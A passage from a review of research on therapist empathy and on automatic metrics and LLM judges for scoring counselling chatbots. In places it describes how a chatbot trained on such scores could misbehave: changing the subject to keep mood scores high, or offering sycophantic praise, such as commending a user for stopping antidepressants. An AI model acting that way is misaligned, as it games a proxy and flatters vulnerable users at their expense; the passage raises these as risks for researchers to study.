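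However, an average correlation of 0.08 from five sets of results is weak evidence that accuracy is useless. In these studies, therapists typically filled in a personality scale or a list of symptoms as they thought the client would, which is a different task from noticing that a client has just become frightened. In a method closer to that task, researchers replay a recording and compare the therapist's guesses with the client's account of each moment, but in 2011 nobody had used it to predict the results of therapy. Attunement scores also rate the reply itself, so they partly resemble observers' ratings, which had a correlation of 0.25 with outcome.

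### Accuracy from session to session

More recent studies have tested whether therapists can tell what clients felt in a particular session. Atzil-Slonim, Bar-Kalifa and colleagues (2019), in *Therapists' Empathic Accuracy Toward Their Clients' Emotions*, followed 93 clients and 62 therapists in a university setting. Clients reported their symptoms before each session. After the session, they rated the positive and negative emotions they had felt during it, and the therapists estimated those ratings.

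The therapists tracked changes in their clients' emotions accurately, and they did better with negative emotions than with positive ones. They also tended to overestimate negative emotions and underestimate positive ones. When therapists misjudged positive emotions, clients reported more symptoms at the next session.

This is good evidence that accurate inference can matter. Perhaps therapists who expect distress overlook relief or pride that a client could build on. A mental health chatbot trained mainly to detect distress might make the same mistake. When a user writes "I actually slept last night, though I'm still a mess", it could respond only to the distress and overlook that the user slept.

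Atzil-Slonim and colleagues found that therapists' estimates of their clients' emotions partly reflected the therapists' own. Therapists and clients often did feel alike, so a therapist who assumed that the client shared their mood would often be right. Accuracy therefore doesn't always come from close attention to the client.

*Is Empathic Accuracy Enough?* (2023) used a similar method with 81 clients and 50 therapists, but had clients rate the quality of each session. Accuracy about negative emotions went with better ratings, while accuracy about positive emotions didn't. The link between accuracy and ratings also depended on how often therapists used exploratory interventions, such as helping a client examine a feeling, but not on how often they used directive ones, such as setting a task. Accuracy seems to help more when the therapist uses it to explore the feeling further.

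The two studies disagree about which emotions matter, but they could both be right because they measured different outcomes. Clients may value a session where the therapist recognised their distress, even if their symptoms haven't improved by the next one. A developer who checked an attunement score against session ratings would then favour accuracy about negative emotions, while one who checked it against later symptoms would favour accuracy about positive emotions.

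### What clients and clinicians perceive

Helpers can misjudge how empathic they seem to the person they are helping. Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues (2020), in *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, studied 41 consultations between women with incurable breast cancer and their oncologists. Both rated the oncologist's empathy from 0 to 100. The patients' ratings averaged 85 and the oncologists' averaged 62, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly correlated (0.12).

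Only the patients' ratings, not the oncologists', predicted how the patients felt. When a patient's rating was ten points higher, she reported about three points less distress on a 50-point scale and half a point more satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 10. Her anxiety also fell by nearly seven points more on a 100-point scale.

Patients answered the questions about empathy, distress and satisfaction after the consultation, so a patient in a good mood might have given favourable answers to all of them. The anxiety result is somewhat more convincing because patients had also rated their anxiety beforehand, but it is imprecise, with a confidence interval from almost no difference to about 13 points.

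The gap between the two views has no simple correction because its direction varies. Hoffstädt and colleagues cite a large study of hospital care in which 78% of clinicians, but only 54% of patients, thought medical encounters involved enough empathy.

Clients also mean different things by empathy. *Proxy patients' perceptions of genetic counselor empathy responses* describes earlier research that found four kinds among psychotherapy clients. Some clients saw empathy as the therapist understanding them accurately, some as sharing their emotion, some as disclosing personal experiences or opinions, and some as being supportive and attentive. A score for emotional fit would mainly cover the first two.

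Clients' empathy ratings also overlap with their other opinions of the therapist. The 2011 chapter by Elliott and colleagues cites a review of more than 20 studies in which these ratings correlated 0.62 with ratings of the therapist's genuineness and 0.53 with ratings of their regard for the client. Some of the association between perceived empathy and outcome may therefore come from a generally good relationship. If so, a score that measured only emotional fit would miss part of what links clients' ratings to outcome.

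### Counting reflections

In their 2023 meta-analysis, Elliott and colleagues asked whether clients do better when therapists make empathic reflections more often, regardless of how good the reflections are. They combined 214 results from 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found virtually no relation. The largest of their three estimates of the overall correlation was 0.02.

| What researchers compared with reflections | Results | Average r |
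|---|---|---|
| What the client did next in the session | 82 | −0.01 |
| The client's rating of a particular reflection, on hearing the recording | 42 | 0.04 |
| How much productive talk the client produced in the same session | 12 | 0.14 |
| Evaluations after the session | 11 | 0.01 |
| Outcome after therapy | 67 | 0.03 |

None of these averages differs significantly from zero. The largest, 0.14, comes from studies that did not account for the order of events. A client who talks openly about wanting to change gives the therapist more to reflect, so the client's talk could be prompting the reflections. For outcome after therapy, the confidence interval runs from −0.06 to 0.13, and its upper end is less than half the 0.28 for empathy.

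Elliott and colleagues cite an older tally, from 2004, of 14 studies that related reflections to outcome. Eight found no association, five found a negative one and one found a positive one. The evidence on other kinds of statements is also mixed. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, found both positive and negative correlations between what therapists said and how patients' symptoms changed.

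The researchers looked at whether some kinds of reflection worked better than others. Reflections of "change talk", in which clients express a desire or a reason to change, had an average correlation of 0.12 with outcome. For summaries of several things the client had said, the average was 0.15. Neither correlation was statistically significant, and the one for summaries came from only five results.

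Complex reflections did no better than simple ones. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a more speculative reflection is more likely to be wrong. A scorer that rewards depth could therefore lead a chatbot to make riskier guesses about its users. The type of therapy, the therapist's experience and the client's problem made no detectable difference.

When a study reported only that a relation wasn't significant, Elliott and colleagues entered its correlation as 0, although the real figure could have been somewhat higher or lower. This favoured a result near zero and would also make the studies look more consistent than they were. However, smaller studies tended to report larger correlations, which often means that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished. The researchers think their estimate of 0.02 may, if anything, be too high.

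### Why empathy and reflections give different results

The two meta-analyses are compatible because one concerns the quality of a therapist's empathy and the other concerns how often therapists use reflections. A therapist can reflect often but badly, or convey understanding with few reflections by remembering a detail or staying quiet at the right moment. Quantitative research on how skilfully therapists deliver reflections would connect the two results, but Elliott and colleagues found none.

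They illustrate the difference with two moments from the therapy of a client they call Paula. Near the end of her treatment, Paula says she has started to stand up for herself. She worries about becoming too aggressive but thinks it is going all right. The therapist nods with her and immediately describes the healthy balance she is finding between taking control and not imposing on others. Paula starts agreeing while the therapist is still talking.

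In an earlier session, the therapist guesses at the self-criticism behind Paula's feelings of failure. Paula is silent, then sighs deeply. After almost nine more seconds she says "no" and gives her own explanation. The therapist has guessed wrong and missed the signs that Paula was about to disagree, which causes a small rupture between them.

A count of reflections would include both. A program that read only Paula's words and the therapist's reply might even score the failed one higher, because it goes further beyond what she said. Paula's response is the clearest evidence of failure, so a scorer needs to consider the client's next turn, as the contingency measures for text do. Even then, a transcript might omit her sigh and record only the "no", and a text chatbot wouldn't receive the sigh.

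How often therapists reflect can also be unrelated to outcome because good therapists adjust it to the client. Suppose one client needs 10 reflections in a session and another, who is confused about her feelings, needs 30. If the therapist gives each the right number and both improve by 12 points, the number of reflections is unrelated to improvement, yet both clients might have done worse with fewer. The result of 0.02 is a good reason not to reward a chatbot for reflecting more often, but it doesn't show that chatbots should stop reflecting.

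Helpline counsellors seem to show more empathy to callers at higher risk of suicide. Sanjeewa and colleagues had annotators rate counsellors on three empathy scales, and ratings on two of them each correlated with the caller's risk at 0.31. If researchers compared calls without accounting for that risk, empathy could appear to be linked to worse results only because the callers in most danger received more of it.

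### Treatments that call for less shared emotion

Nook and Zaki (2026) argue in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science* that therapists should adjust their empathy to the goal of the session instead of maximising it. They distinguish sharing a client's emotion, understanding what the client thinks and feels, and wanting the client to be better off. The three often occur together, but a therapist can increase one while reducing another.

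Nook and Zaki's main example is exposure therapy, in which clients deliberately face what they fear. A therapist who shares too much of the client's anxiety may struggle to bear it and offer repeated reassurance. The reassurance calms the client briefly but reinforces the belief that they can't cope alone. Nook and Zaki cite several studies in which therapists who described themselves as more empathic delivered exposure therapy less well. By contrast, they think therapists should share more of the client's emotion in motivational interviewing.

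Their model still needs direct testing, and delivering a treatment less well doesn't necessarily lead to a poorer outcome. But the argument applies strongly to metrics that reward mirroring. During an exposure exercise, the distance formula for valence and arousal would give a better score to a therapist who became as frightened as the client. A score for accurate understanding would avoid this problem, because a therapist can recognise fear while staying calm.

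Clients also respond differently to empathy. In their 2011 chapter, Elliott and colleagues cite an older review in which suspicious, poorly motivated clients who reacted against authority did relatively badly with especially empathic and accepting therapists. They also warn that some fragile clients find ordinary expressions of empathy intrusive. A chatbot that names every feeling could be less attuned to these users than one that keeps some distance.

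### Whether empathy causes improvement

The correlation of 0.28 could be partly due to improvement making therapists seem more empathic. Suppose a client's total on the Outcome Questionnaire-45 falls from 90 to 70 in the first five sessions. The client then gives the therapist a high rating for empathy and finishes treatment at 66. A researcher who compares that rating with the whole 24-point improvement includes 20 points that came before it. Only the last four points could have resulted from the empathy the client had just rated, and even those might have another cause.

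The problem is worse when the outcome is itself an opinion of the therapy, because a grateful client is likely to rate both empathy and satisfaction highly. Some studies in the 2011 meta-analysis used satisfaction or clients' ratings of their progress as the outcome, and the relation with empathy was slightly stronger for broad measures like these.

Clients can also affect how much empathy a therapist shows. Elliott and colleagues cite early studies in which therapists were more empathic with clients who had fewer problems in daily life, and note that people who talk openly about their experience are easier to understand. Such clients might have recovered faster than others even with a less empathic therapist. In *Mutuality of Rogers's therapeutic conditions and treatment progress*, a study of the first three sessions, clients' ratings of the relationship were more closely related to progress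 when client and therapist rated each other highly. This fits the idea that client and therapist create empathy together, which makes it harder to credit the therapist alone.

In an article for BACP, the British counselling association, one writer describes becoming more cautious about the importance of the therapeutic relationship while reviewing the research. Readers often cite the writer's book for the message that the relationship is what counts. The relationship was the strongest predictor of outcome after client factors, but the evidence was correlational.

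In the work of Atzil-Slonim and colleagues, therapists made their estimates before clients reported the next session's symptoms, so those later symptoms can't have caused the misreading. But a client who was already getting worse might have been both harder to read and more likely to have symptoms at the next session.

Researchers can also measure a therapist's skill with people other than the therapist's own clients. In the Facilitative Interpersonal Skills task, therapists respond to filmed clients, so their scores can't be a result of gratitude from clients who recovered. Anderson and colleagues found that therapists who did better on the task had clients who improved more. This strengthens the case that something about the therapist affects outcomes, although the score combines empathy with persuasiveness, hopefulness and other skills.

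The most direct test would randomly assign clients to empathic or unempathic therapists, which Elliott and colleagues consider impractical and unethical. Developers can run a milder version by comparing two acceptable styles of chatbot reply, provided that the chatbot responds properly to signs of danger in both.

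## Automatic scores on recorded counselling sessions

Most research on human therapists depends on people listening to recordings. By one estimate, a trained person takes 90 to 120 minutes to code 20 minutes of motivational interviewing, so even in large trials researchers code only a small share of the sessions. Programs can score every session, and their scores agree fairly well with those of human raters. But the "quality" they predict is often a human rating of the counsellor's style, and none of the studies in this section shows that raising a counsellor's score would help clients.

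### Predicting a rater's empathy score

*Rate My Therapist* (Xiao, Imel and colleagues, 2015) describes an early program that turned a raw recording into an empathy score without human help. Xiao and colleagues tested it on 200 sessions of 20 minutes each, from a trial that trained addiction counsellors in Washington State. Some clients were real and others were playing a part. Human raters who didn't know who the counsellors were had scored empathy from 1 to 7, using an earlier version of the MITI.

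The program detected speech, separated the two speakers, guessed which one was the counsellor and transcribed the words. It then used two statistical models of language, one built from high-empathy sessions and one from low-empathy sessions. Each model estimated how likely it was that a counsellor in its kind of session would say a given utterance, and the program calculated

score = P_high / (P_high + P_low).

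An utterance that is three times as likely in a high-empathy session as in a low-empathy one scores 0.75. The program averaged these scores over the session and converted the averages into a predicted rating. Xiao and colleagues ran each test on a counsellor whose sessions they had not used to train the empathy model.

The transcripts had a word error rate of 44.6%. Even so, the program's predictions correlated at 0.65 with the human ratings, compared with 0.71 when it used transcripts made by people. The table shows how well it sorted sessions into high and low empathy. The F-score is calculated like macro-F1, but only for the "high" label.

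| Method | Accuracy | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Always answering "high" | 60.5% | 75.4% |
| Fully automatic program | 82.0% | 86.1% |
| Program with human transcripts | 85.0% | 88.6% |
| One human rater, compared with the raters' average | 89.9% | 90.3% |

The figure for human raters is somewhat flattering, because each rater's own score counted towards the average. It also comes from only 63 sessions.

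The choice of sessions made the task easier. The high-empathy group averaged 5.9 and the low-empathy group 2.2, with little variation inside either group, so the difference between the groups accounts for about 91% of the variation in ratings. The correlation of 0.65 therefore mostly reflects the program's ability to tell high-empathy sessions from low-empathy ones. The correlation would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, where many sessions would fall in the middle.

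The program was also designed to score only the counsellor's words, so it couldn't check whether a reply fitted what the client had said. "It sounds like you're worried" would get the same score whether the client was worried or delighted. The phrases most typical of high empathy included "it sounds like" and "what I'm hearing". Those most typical of low empathy included "using card a", "past twelve months" and "please answer the", which seem to come from questionnaires. So the program may have been partly detecting whether the counsellor was working through a form.

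People supplied the ratings, so the agreement can't come from one model producing both the ratings and the automatic scores. But the study didn't measure whether clients drank less or felt better, so it can't show whether the high-scoring style caused improvement. Xiao and colleagues recommend using such scores alongside human supervision and never using them to punish counsellors.

Later systems were designed for less controlled conditions. *Automated Evaluation Of Psychotherapy Skills Using Speech And Language Technologies* (2021) tested a scoring platform on sessions that a US university counselling centre was recording continuously. *Leveraging Multimodal Self-Consistency Reasoning in Coding Motivational Interviewing for Alcohol Use Reduction* (2026) presents a method that codes clients' speech directly from audio, for use where good transcripts are unavailable.

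### Coding each utterance with an LLM

A counsellor can't tell from a single empathy score what to change. *Automated Coding of Counsellor and Client Behaviours in Motivational Interviewing Transcripts* (Ali, 2025) presents AutoMISC, a program that gives more detail by labelling every utterance. It uses a version of the Motivational Interviewing Skill Code with 19 categories for counsellors and 17 for clients. An LLM divides each turn into single thoughts, since one turn may contain both a reflection and a question. It then assigns each thought to a broad group, and then to a specific category within that group.

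Ali compared the labels with human ones for 821 utterances from ten conversations between smokers and a chatbot. The best version, which used GPT-4.1, chose the right category 70% of the time. Its macro-F1 was only 0.42 for counsellors and 0.41 for clients, because it did worse on the rarer categories. It did much better with broad groups, reaching 88% accuracy when it only had to decide whether a client was speaking for change, against change or neither.

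These figures are probably a little optimistic, because Ali revised the instructions to the LLM after checking its performance against the same human labels. Ali reports that three undergraduates and a graduate student supplied those labels and settled disagreements in a meeting with expert clinicians. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot for Moving Smokers* (2025), a paper from the same project, instead lists two expert clinicians and two non-experts as the labellers.

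A bigger weakness is that the test contained very little bad counselling. AutoMISC itself classified 99% of the chatbot's utterances as following the method. If that held in the ten test conversations, only about six of the 580 counsellor utterances broke the method's rules, for instance by confronting the client or giving advice without permission. That is too few to show whether AutoMISC recognises such mistakes.

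Ali's second test used 258 transcripts that experts had labelled as high or low quality. AutoMISC coded the transcripts, and a simple statistical model then predicted the experts' labels from one or more summary figures.

| Summary figure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Share of counsellor utterances that follow the method | 87% |
| Share of client utterances that favour change | 75% |
| Ratio of reflections to questions | 70% |
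| All three together | 86% |

Always guessing "high" would be right about 60% of the time. The ratio of reflections to questions, which the MITI also uses, improved least on that, and combining all three figures did no better than using the first alone.

The percentage of utterances that follow the method was the most successful measure for these transcripts, but it is of little use for comparing good chatbots. Ali also used AutoMISC to analyse two versions of the smoking chatbot, with 106 and 93 participants. Both versions followed the method in 99% of utterances, so the measure couldn't distinguish them. Participants perceived one version as more empathic than the other, yet a week later confidence in quitting had risen by an average of 1.7 points out of 10 in both groups.

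The client's side of the conversation was somewhat more informative. Ali converted the client codes into a motivation score and measured how steeply it rose during the conversation. The slope correlated with the gain in confidence at 0.28 for one version and 0.20 for the other, though the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. An LLM scored the conversation but participants reported their own confidence, so the correlation can't be an artifact of one model producing both measures. It still isn't evidence of cause, because someone who is already becoming determined to quit may both talk that way and feel more confident a week later.

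### What "high quality" meant in the transcripts

The labelled transcripts come from a public collection used in *What Makes a Good Counselor?* (Pérez-Rosas, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The collection covers motivational interviewing videos from sites such as YouTube and Vimeo, many of them demonstrations. The labels "high quality" and "low quality" record whether the counsellor followed the principles of motivational interviewing, not whether anyone quit smoking or felt less distressed.

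AutoMISC counted how often counsellors followed the method and used the count to predict, with 87% accuracy, whether experts thought they had followed it. This is good evidence that the automatic codes capture something experts recognise, but it doesn't show how accurately the program can identify counselling that works. Demonstrations may also be easier to classify than ordinary sessions, particularly if some of the videos were made to show trainees what to avoid.

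Another program reached a similar accuracy on the same collection without measuring empathy or adherence to the method. *Estimating Quality in Therapeutic Conversations* (Rueda, Perivolaris and colleagues, 2025) calculated 42 features for each of 253 transcripts from the collection, 150 of high quality and 103 of low quality. The features covered the length of turns, the similarity of topic between sentences, positive or negative tone, and the number of questions. The most useful was how many words the client spoke per turn. This is a sensible clue to quality, since a client may say little because the counsellor is lecturing, but it can't show whether a quiet counsellor is also understanding.

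Rueda and colleagues' best classifier had an accuracy of 76.7% before they added artificial data and 88.9% afterwards. They used SMOTE, a technique that creates new cases with values between those of existing ones. If clients average 10 words per turn in one low-quality transcript and 14 in a similar one, SMOTE might add a case with an average of 12. This can help a classifier when one group is small, but it adds no data from real counselling sessions.

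Data augmentation can badly inflate accuracy if researchers create the artificial cases before choosing the test set, because near-copies of the test cases end up in the training data. Rueda and colleagues avoided this by setting the test sessions aside first. Their improvement is still unreliable because the test set had only 18 sessions. Accuracy rose from 76.7% (an average of about 14 sessions) to 88.9% (16 sessions), a gain of roughly two sessions. The 95% confidence interval for the higher figure runs from about 65% to 99%.

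The researchers also trained three kinds of classifier on four versions of the training data and tested all of them on the same 18 sessions, so the best of the 12 results is probably partly due to luck. To balance the groups without inventing cases, Rueda and colleagues had discarded 50 real high-quality sessions from the training data, but the augmented versions could use them again. Some of the gain from augmentation may have come from those real sessions.

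The more cautious estimate of accuracy is therefore 77%, compared with 50% for guessing in a balanced test. The most accurate classifier correctly classified all nine high-quality sessions but misclassified two of the nine low-quality ones as high-quality, which is the worse kind of error for a supervisor.

AutoMISC reached 87% accuracy and Rueda and colleagues reached 89%, but the two results are not independent because they used nearly the same transcripts and the same expert labels. The two studies used very different features, and their similar accuracy suggests that the good and bad videos differ in many obvious ways, from the counsellor's technique to how much the client gets to say.

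### What clients say after an empathic reply

Two large studies from 2026 looked at clients' reactions instead of experts' labels. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined how a therapist's turn related to what the client said next. It used transcripts of real therapy from a library collection, with 119,233 client utterances from 1,573 sessions but only 37 clients.

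GPT-4o-mini scored the therapist's empathy using the EPITOME scheme with an added code for reflection. The researchers analysed exploration separately. GPT-4o-mini also scored how much clients disclosed about themselves, and it scored the rapport in each session using an observer-rated version of the Working Alliance Inventory. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored nine emotions in each client utterance. The researchers first used GPT-4o-mini for this, but it agreed too little with human raters on fear, anxiety and depression.

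The table gives regression coefficients, with every quantity converted to standard deviations.

| In the client's next turn | Empathy | Exploration | Rapport in the previous session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-disclosure | 0.086 | 0.086 | −0.003 |
| Sadness, anxiety, fear and depression | 0.118 | 0.078 | −0.017 |
| Anger, contempt and disgust | 0.020 | −0.011 | −0.004 |
| Enjoyment | −0.037 | −0.041 | 0.017 |

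After more empathic turns, clients disclosed slightly more, expressed more distress about themselves and sounded less happy. Earlier rapport was unrelated to disclosure and had no reliable link with negative emotion. Chen and colleagues point out that the model's rapport scores reflect an outside observer's view of the relationship, which often differs from the client's. The rapport results therefore don't show that trust is unimportant to clients.

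All of these relations are small, and with so many utterances, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (Chen, Swartz and colleagues, 2026), a version of the paper with fuller appendices, reports that empathy, exploration, rapport and the number of earlier sessions jointly explained 1.6% of the variation in self-directed distress and 1.1% of the variation in disclosure.

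The study can't show that empathy caused either change. Therapists tend to respond with empathy when a client is already upset, and a client who is upset in one turn is often still upset in the next. Chen and colleagues didn't adjust for the client's previous emotion. Even if empathy had no effect, a correlation of 0.25 between empathy and the client's current sadness, and of 0.5 between current sadness and sadness in the next turn, would produce a correlation of 0.125 between empathy and later sadness. That is about the size of the relation they found.

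Using different models to score empathy and emotion reduces one source of error, because a quirk of GPT-4o-mini can't affect both scores. The disclosure scores don't have this protection. The emotion scores weren't fully independent either, because Gemini scored each client turn together with the five turns before it, including the therapist's reply. If the therapist had just said "That must have been heartbreaking" and the client answered "Yeah", Gemini might have scored the answer as sadder than it would have without the therapist's words. Researchers could test this by hiding the therapist's turns and scoring the emotions again.

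Trained students rated samples of the transcripts, and their averaged ratings agreed with the models' scores at ICCs from 0.60 to 0.81, which gives the scores some support. But the students weren't clinicians, and no client reported whether the therapy had helped. Chen and colleagues say their method is suitable for large-scale research but not yet for guiding clinical decisions.

### Why more sadness can be a good sign

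A client can sound sadder without getting worse. Suppose a man spends ten minutes describing the arrangements for his mother's funeral in a cheerful voice. The therapist says, "You've been looking after everyone else this week." He replies, "I haven't cried once. I'm scared that if I start, I won't stop." A program would record a sharp rise in sadness and fear, but he was probably just as sad before and has only now said so.

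Talking about grief may help a client. Chen and colleagues cite research in which clients who expressed their emotions were more likely to improve, and a therapist can do little about grief that a client keeps hidden. On this reading, distress rose slightly after empathic turns because clients felt safe enough to be open. Disclosure also rose, which fits this explanation.

A score that rewards improved mood from one turn to the next would count the therapist's reply as a failure. If the therapist had asked about holiday plans instead, the man might have stayed cheerful, and the score would have been better. Training a chatbot on such a score could teach it to change the subject whenever a user was about to mention something painful. The distress-recovery score for the robot listener has this problem.

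Rewarding sadness would be no better, since a cruel remark also makes people sad, and some clients go over the same painful thoughts without making progress. Researchers can't tell these cases apart using only the next turn. They need to know how the client feels later, ideally weeks later, though even knowing how the client feels at the end of the session would be more informative.

### Affirmation and reflection in Japanese text sessions

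*Beyond Reflection* (Inaba, 2026) compared the first and second halves of 6,589 hour-long text counselling sessions in Japanese. In each session, a professional counsellor or trainee talked with a person playing a client, who then rated the session on 20 items, for a total of up to 100 points.

Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 306,495 counsellor messages into 11 types. For example, "That must have been painful for you" is a reflection, and "It is wonderful that you have been able to keep trying that hard" is an affirmation. A message that only accepts or shares a feeling doesn't count as an affirmation. The same model rated the client's distress from 0 to 3 throughout each conversation, and Inaba subtracted the average rating for the first half from the average for the second.

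A negative correlation in the table means clients' distress fell more, or rose less, in sessions with more of that type of message. The adjusted figures account for how distressed the client was in the first half.

| Type of message | Correlation with change in distress | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmation | −0.201 | −0.200 |
| Suggestion | −0.130 | −0.119 |
| Paraphrase of facts | −0.018 | −0.034 |
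| Reflection of feelings or meaning | 0.024 | 0.075 |
| Open question | 0.077 | 0.049 |
| Closed question | 0.126 | 0.117 |

Affirmation had the strongest relation with relief, but a correlation of −0.201 accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Reflection was unrelated to relief before adjustment and was associated with slightly less relief after adjustment. This fits the meta-analysis of human therapy that found virtually no relation between the frequency of reflections and outcome.

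Inaba's result for reflection does not show that reflections keep clients distressed, because clients who remain upset may simply give the counsellor more to reflect. The result resembles that of Chen and colleagues, who found that empathic turns, including reflections, came before more expressed sadness. One study treats continued distress as a lack of relief, while the other suggests that it may be a sign of openness. Without later information about the clients, neither study can show which interpretation is right.

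The people playing clients also rated the sessions, which gives a partly separate measure. Affirmations made up 9.9% of counsellors' messages in the third of sessions that role-players rated highest and 6.5% in the third they rated lowest. Reflections were also slightly more common in the top third (20.4% against 18.4%), so the role-players may have valued them even though distress didn't fall. The top third had fewer questions (about 29% of messages against 37%) and more brief signals of listening, such as "I see" (7.5% against 5.7%), although automatic judges tend to undervalue short replies.

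Gemini scored both affirmation and distress in the analysis linking the two. It scored each client message using the earlier conversation as context, including the counsellor's praise, which might have made the client seem less distressed. Gemini's labels agreed with those of two crowdworkers about as well as the workers agreed with each other. However, the workers gave a different label to about a third of the messages Gemini labelled as affirmations. The sample they checked contained only about ten affirmations.

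The role-players' ratings don't have the shared-model problem, but they aren't independent of the distress scores, because a role-player who liked the counsellor could both give a high rating and write more hopeful lines for their character. The clients' problems were role-played, so the study couldn't track real distress after the session.

Inaba tested other explanations for the result. Counsellors might praise clients who have already started to feel better, but affirmation early in the session was also associated with later relief (−0.101), and counsellors were slightly more likely to affirm a client who was currently more distressed. The result could also arise because skilled counsellors praise more, but when Inaba compared sessions by the same counsellor, those with more affirmation still had better results.

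That relation is modest. In sessions by the same counsellor, 3.5 percentage points more affirmation, about the gap between the top and bottom thirds, went with only about 0.04 points less distress on the 0-to-3 scale and a rating three points higher out of 100. The top and bottom thirds actually differed by 0.35 points in distress change, so most of that difference must have other sources.

These checks make simple reverse causation less likely, but they can't establish that affirmation brings relief. The client's own progress could still explain the link within a session. A client who writes "I did manage to go outside today" sounds less distressed and also gives the counsellor something to praise. Separating the effect of affirmation from the effect of the client's progress would take a randomised experiment.

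Inaba also tested whether the pattern appeared outside the Japanese sessions. The test used a statistical model trained to distinguish high-rated from low-rated sessions by how often counsellors used affirmation, reflection, questions, suggestions and other messages. Inaba applied this model to ESConv, the collection of English chats with peer supporters. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.072 with emotional improvement in those chats, which accounts for about half of 1% of the variation. Because the model combined the frequencies of all five message types, the result doesn't show that affirmation was responsible for the correlation.

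### When praise becomes the target

The study counted affirmations without judging their quality. A developer who read only the correlations might reward a chatbot for affirming its users more often, but Inaba warns that indiscriminate praise from an LLM could turn into sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Inaba calls for research that separates praise for something specific the client has done from generic compliments.

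Even specific praise can be bad counselling. A chatbot could tell the user who suddenly stopped taking antidepressants, "It took real strength to take charge of your own health like that." The sentence names an action and presents it as a strength, so a program that counts affirmations would probably count it as one. But the reply would also encourage the user to stay off the antidepressants, when stopping them may be causing the crying and sleeplessness. A better reply would praise the user for talking about the problem and advise them to ring a doctor, but a simple count would score both replies the same.

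## How automatic judges compare with experts and users

Researchers can compare an LLM judge's ratings with those of the user or of experts who read the transcript. Users know how a reply made them feel, while experts are more likely to notice bad advice or a missed sign of danger. LLM judges rank whole models for empathy roughly as experts do, but they score too generously and are poor at predicting which reply a particular user preferred.

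### The user's own report

AttuneBench uses the participants' own labels as the standard. Lubrano and colleagues gave each participant a random topic, such as debt, dating or a hobby, and connected them to one of eight chatbots without telling them which. Participants rated their mood before and after the conversation and tagged emotional shifts during it. They then reviewed the chatbot's replies one at a time. For each reply, they answered yes-or-no questions and compared three versions: the original, one the chatbot wrote after seeing their preferences, and one they wrote themselves.

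Eleven newer models then worked through the same 200 conversations turn by turn without seeing the labels. Each model wrote its own reply and guessed the participant's emotion tags, yes-or-no answers and ranking of the three versions. Mistral Large, the LLM judge, graded the models' own replies for emotional appropriateness, tone, helpfulness and overall quality.

| Task | Lowest score | Highest score |
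|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotions the participant tagged (F-score) | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.106 | GPT-5.5, 0.141 |
| The same, with partial credit for similar emotions | Mistral Large, 0.227 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.278 |
| Recognising what the chatbot did | Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.832 | Mistral Large, 0.862 |
| Predicting what the participant wanted it to do | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.767 | Mistral Large, 0.827 |
| Picking the version the participant preferred, from two | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.450 | Claude Opus 4.7, 0.646 |
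| Writing a reply that the judge graded highly | Qwen 2.5 72B, 0.691 | Claude Opus 4.6, 0.844 |

Random guessing would pick the preferred version half the time, so the best model was only moderately better than chance and three models were worse. Partial credit depends on distance in valence and arousal, as in the text methods described earlier.

Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate model at picking the preferred version and the least accurate at predicting what participants wanted the chatbot to do. Across conversations, scores on these two tasks were practically unrelated (correlation −0.097). The judged quality of a model's own replies had its highest correlation, 0.248, with a composite of several tasks. Its correlation was 0.12 with picking the preferred version and 0.09 with naming the emotions.

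Lubrano and colleagues conclude that recognising emotion, judging behaviour, predicting preferences and writing good replies are largely separate abilities. The low correlations probably make these abilities look somewhat more separate than they are. Most conversations had only five or six turns, so each score is based on few answers, and random error pulls correlations towards zero. But the models also ranked differently on different tasks when their scores were averaged over all 200 conversations, which is harder to explain by chance.

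Participants never saw the replies that the judge scored, so the correlation of 0.248 doesn't measure whether they liked the replies it scored highly. A more direct comparison uses participants' ratings of how well the chatbot had fitted what they needed, which are close to a user's own attunement score. The ratings had four levels, from "mostly off-target or intrusive" to "very well-matched and adaptive". GPT-5.5 predicted the rating correctly in 46.5% of conversations. Mistral Large, which had judged the replies, was right in 24.5%, and guessing among the four levels would give 25%.

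The judge's grades could also change for reasons that had little to do with the user. In a smaller test with 25 conversations, the models received each participant's psychological profile. Claude Opus 4.7 picked the preferred version more often (0.695), but the judge's grade for Claude's own replies fell from about 0.84 to 0.51. Lubrano and colleagues suspect the format of the replies caused the judge to misgrade them.

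*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split using 480 test items in Chinese and English. Of nine models, GPT-5 had the second-highest accuracy in both languages on questions with correct answers, such as which emotion someone is hiding. But in head-to-head comparisons of emotional dialogue, it came last in Chinese and eighth in English. It tended to acknowledge a feeling briefly and then offer a list of solutions. Kimi K2 came first in English dialogue, though it answered only 47% of the English questions correctly.

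Some of those questions asked the model to judge how serious a psychological crisis was. In English, GPT-5 chose the right level 64% of the time and Kimi K2 52%. A developer who chose between them by the dialogue ratings would have picked the one worse at assessing crises. This may be less dangerous than it sounds, since most models tended to overestimate the severity when the signals were mixed.

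### How far a user's report can be trusted

Users don't always agree with their own earlier answers. Lubrano and colleagues asked three people to read seven of the conversations and predict the participants' labels. One of the three had taken part in one of those conversations and, weeks later, tried to reproduce their original answers. They matched about 80% of their own yes-or-no preferences and 60% of their choices between versions, and gave a different rating for how well the chatbot had fitted their needs. One conversation is too little for a precise estimate, but it suggests that no judge could match users' reports perfectly.

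Other people weren't much better than the models at this task. The three readers picked the preferred version 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, compared with an average of 54% for the models on the same conversations. Their F-scores for naming emotions were between 0.17 and 0.19, slightly above the best model's score on the full set. Some of what users feel and want isn't in the transcript, so a better judge can agree with users more often, but not always.

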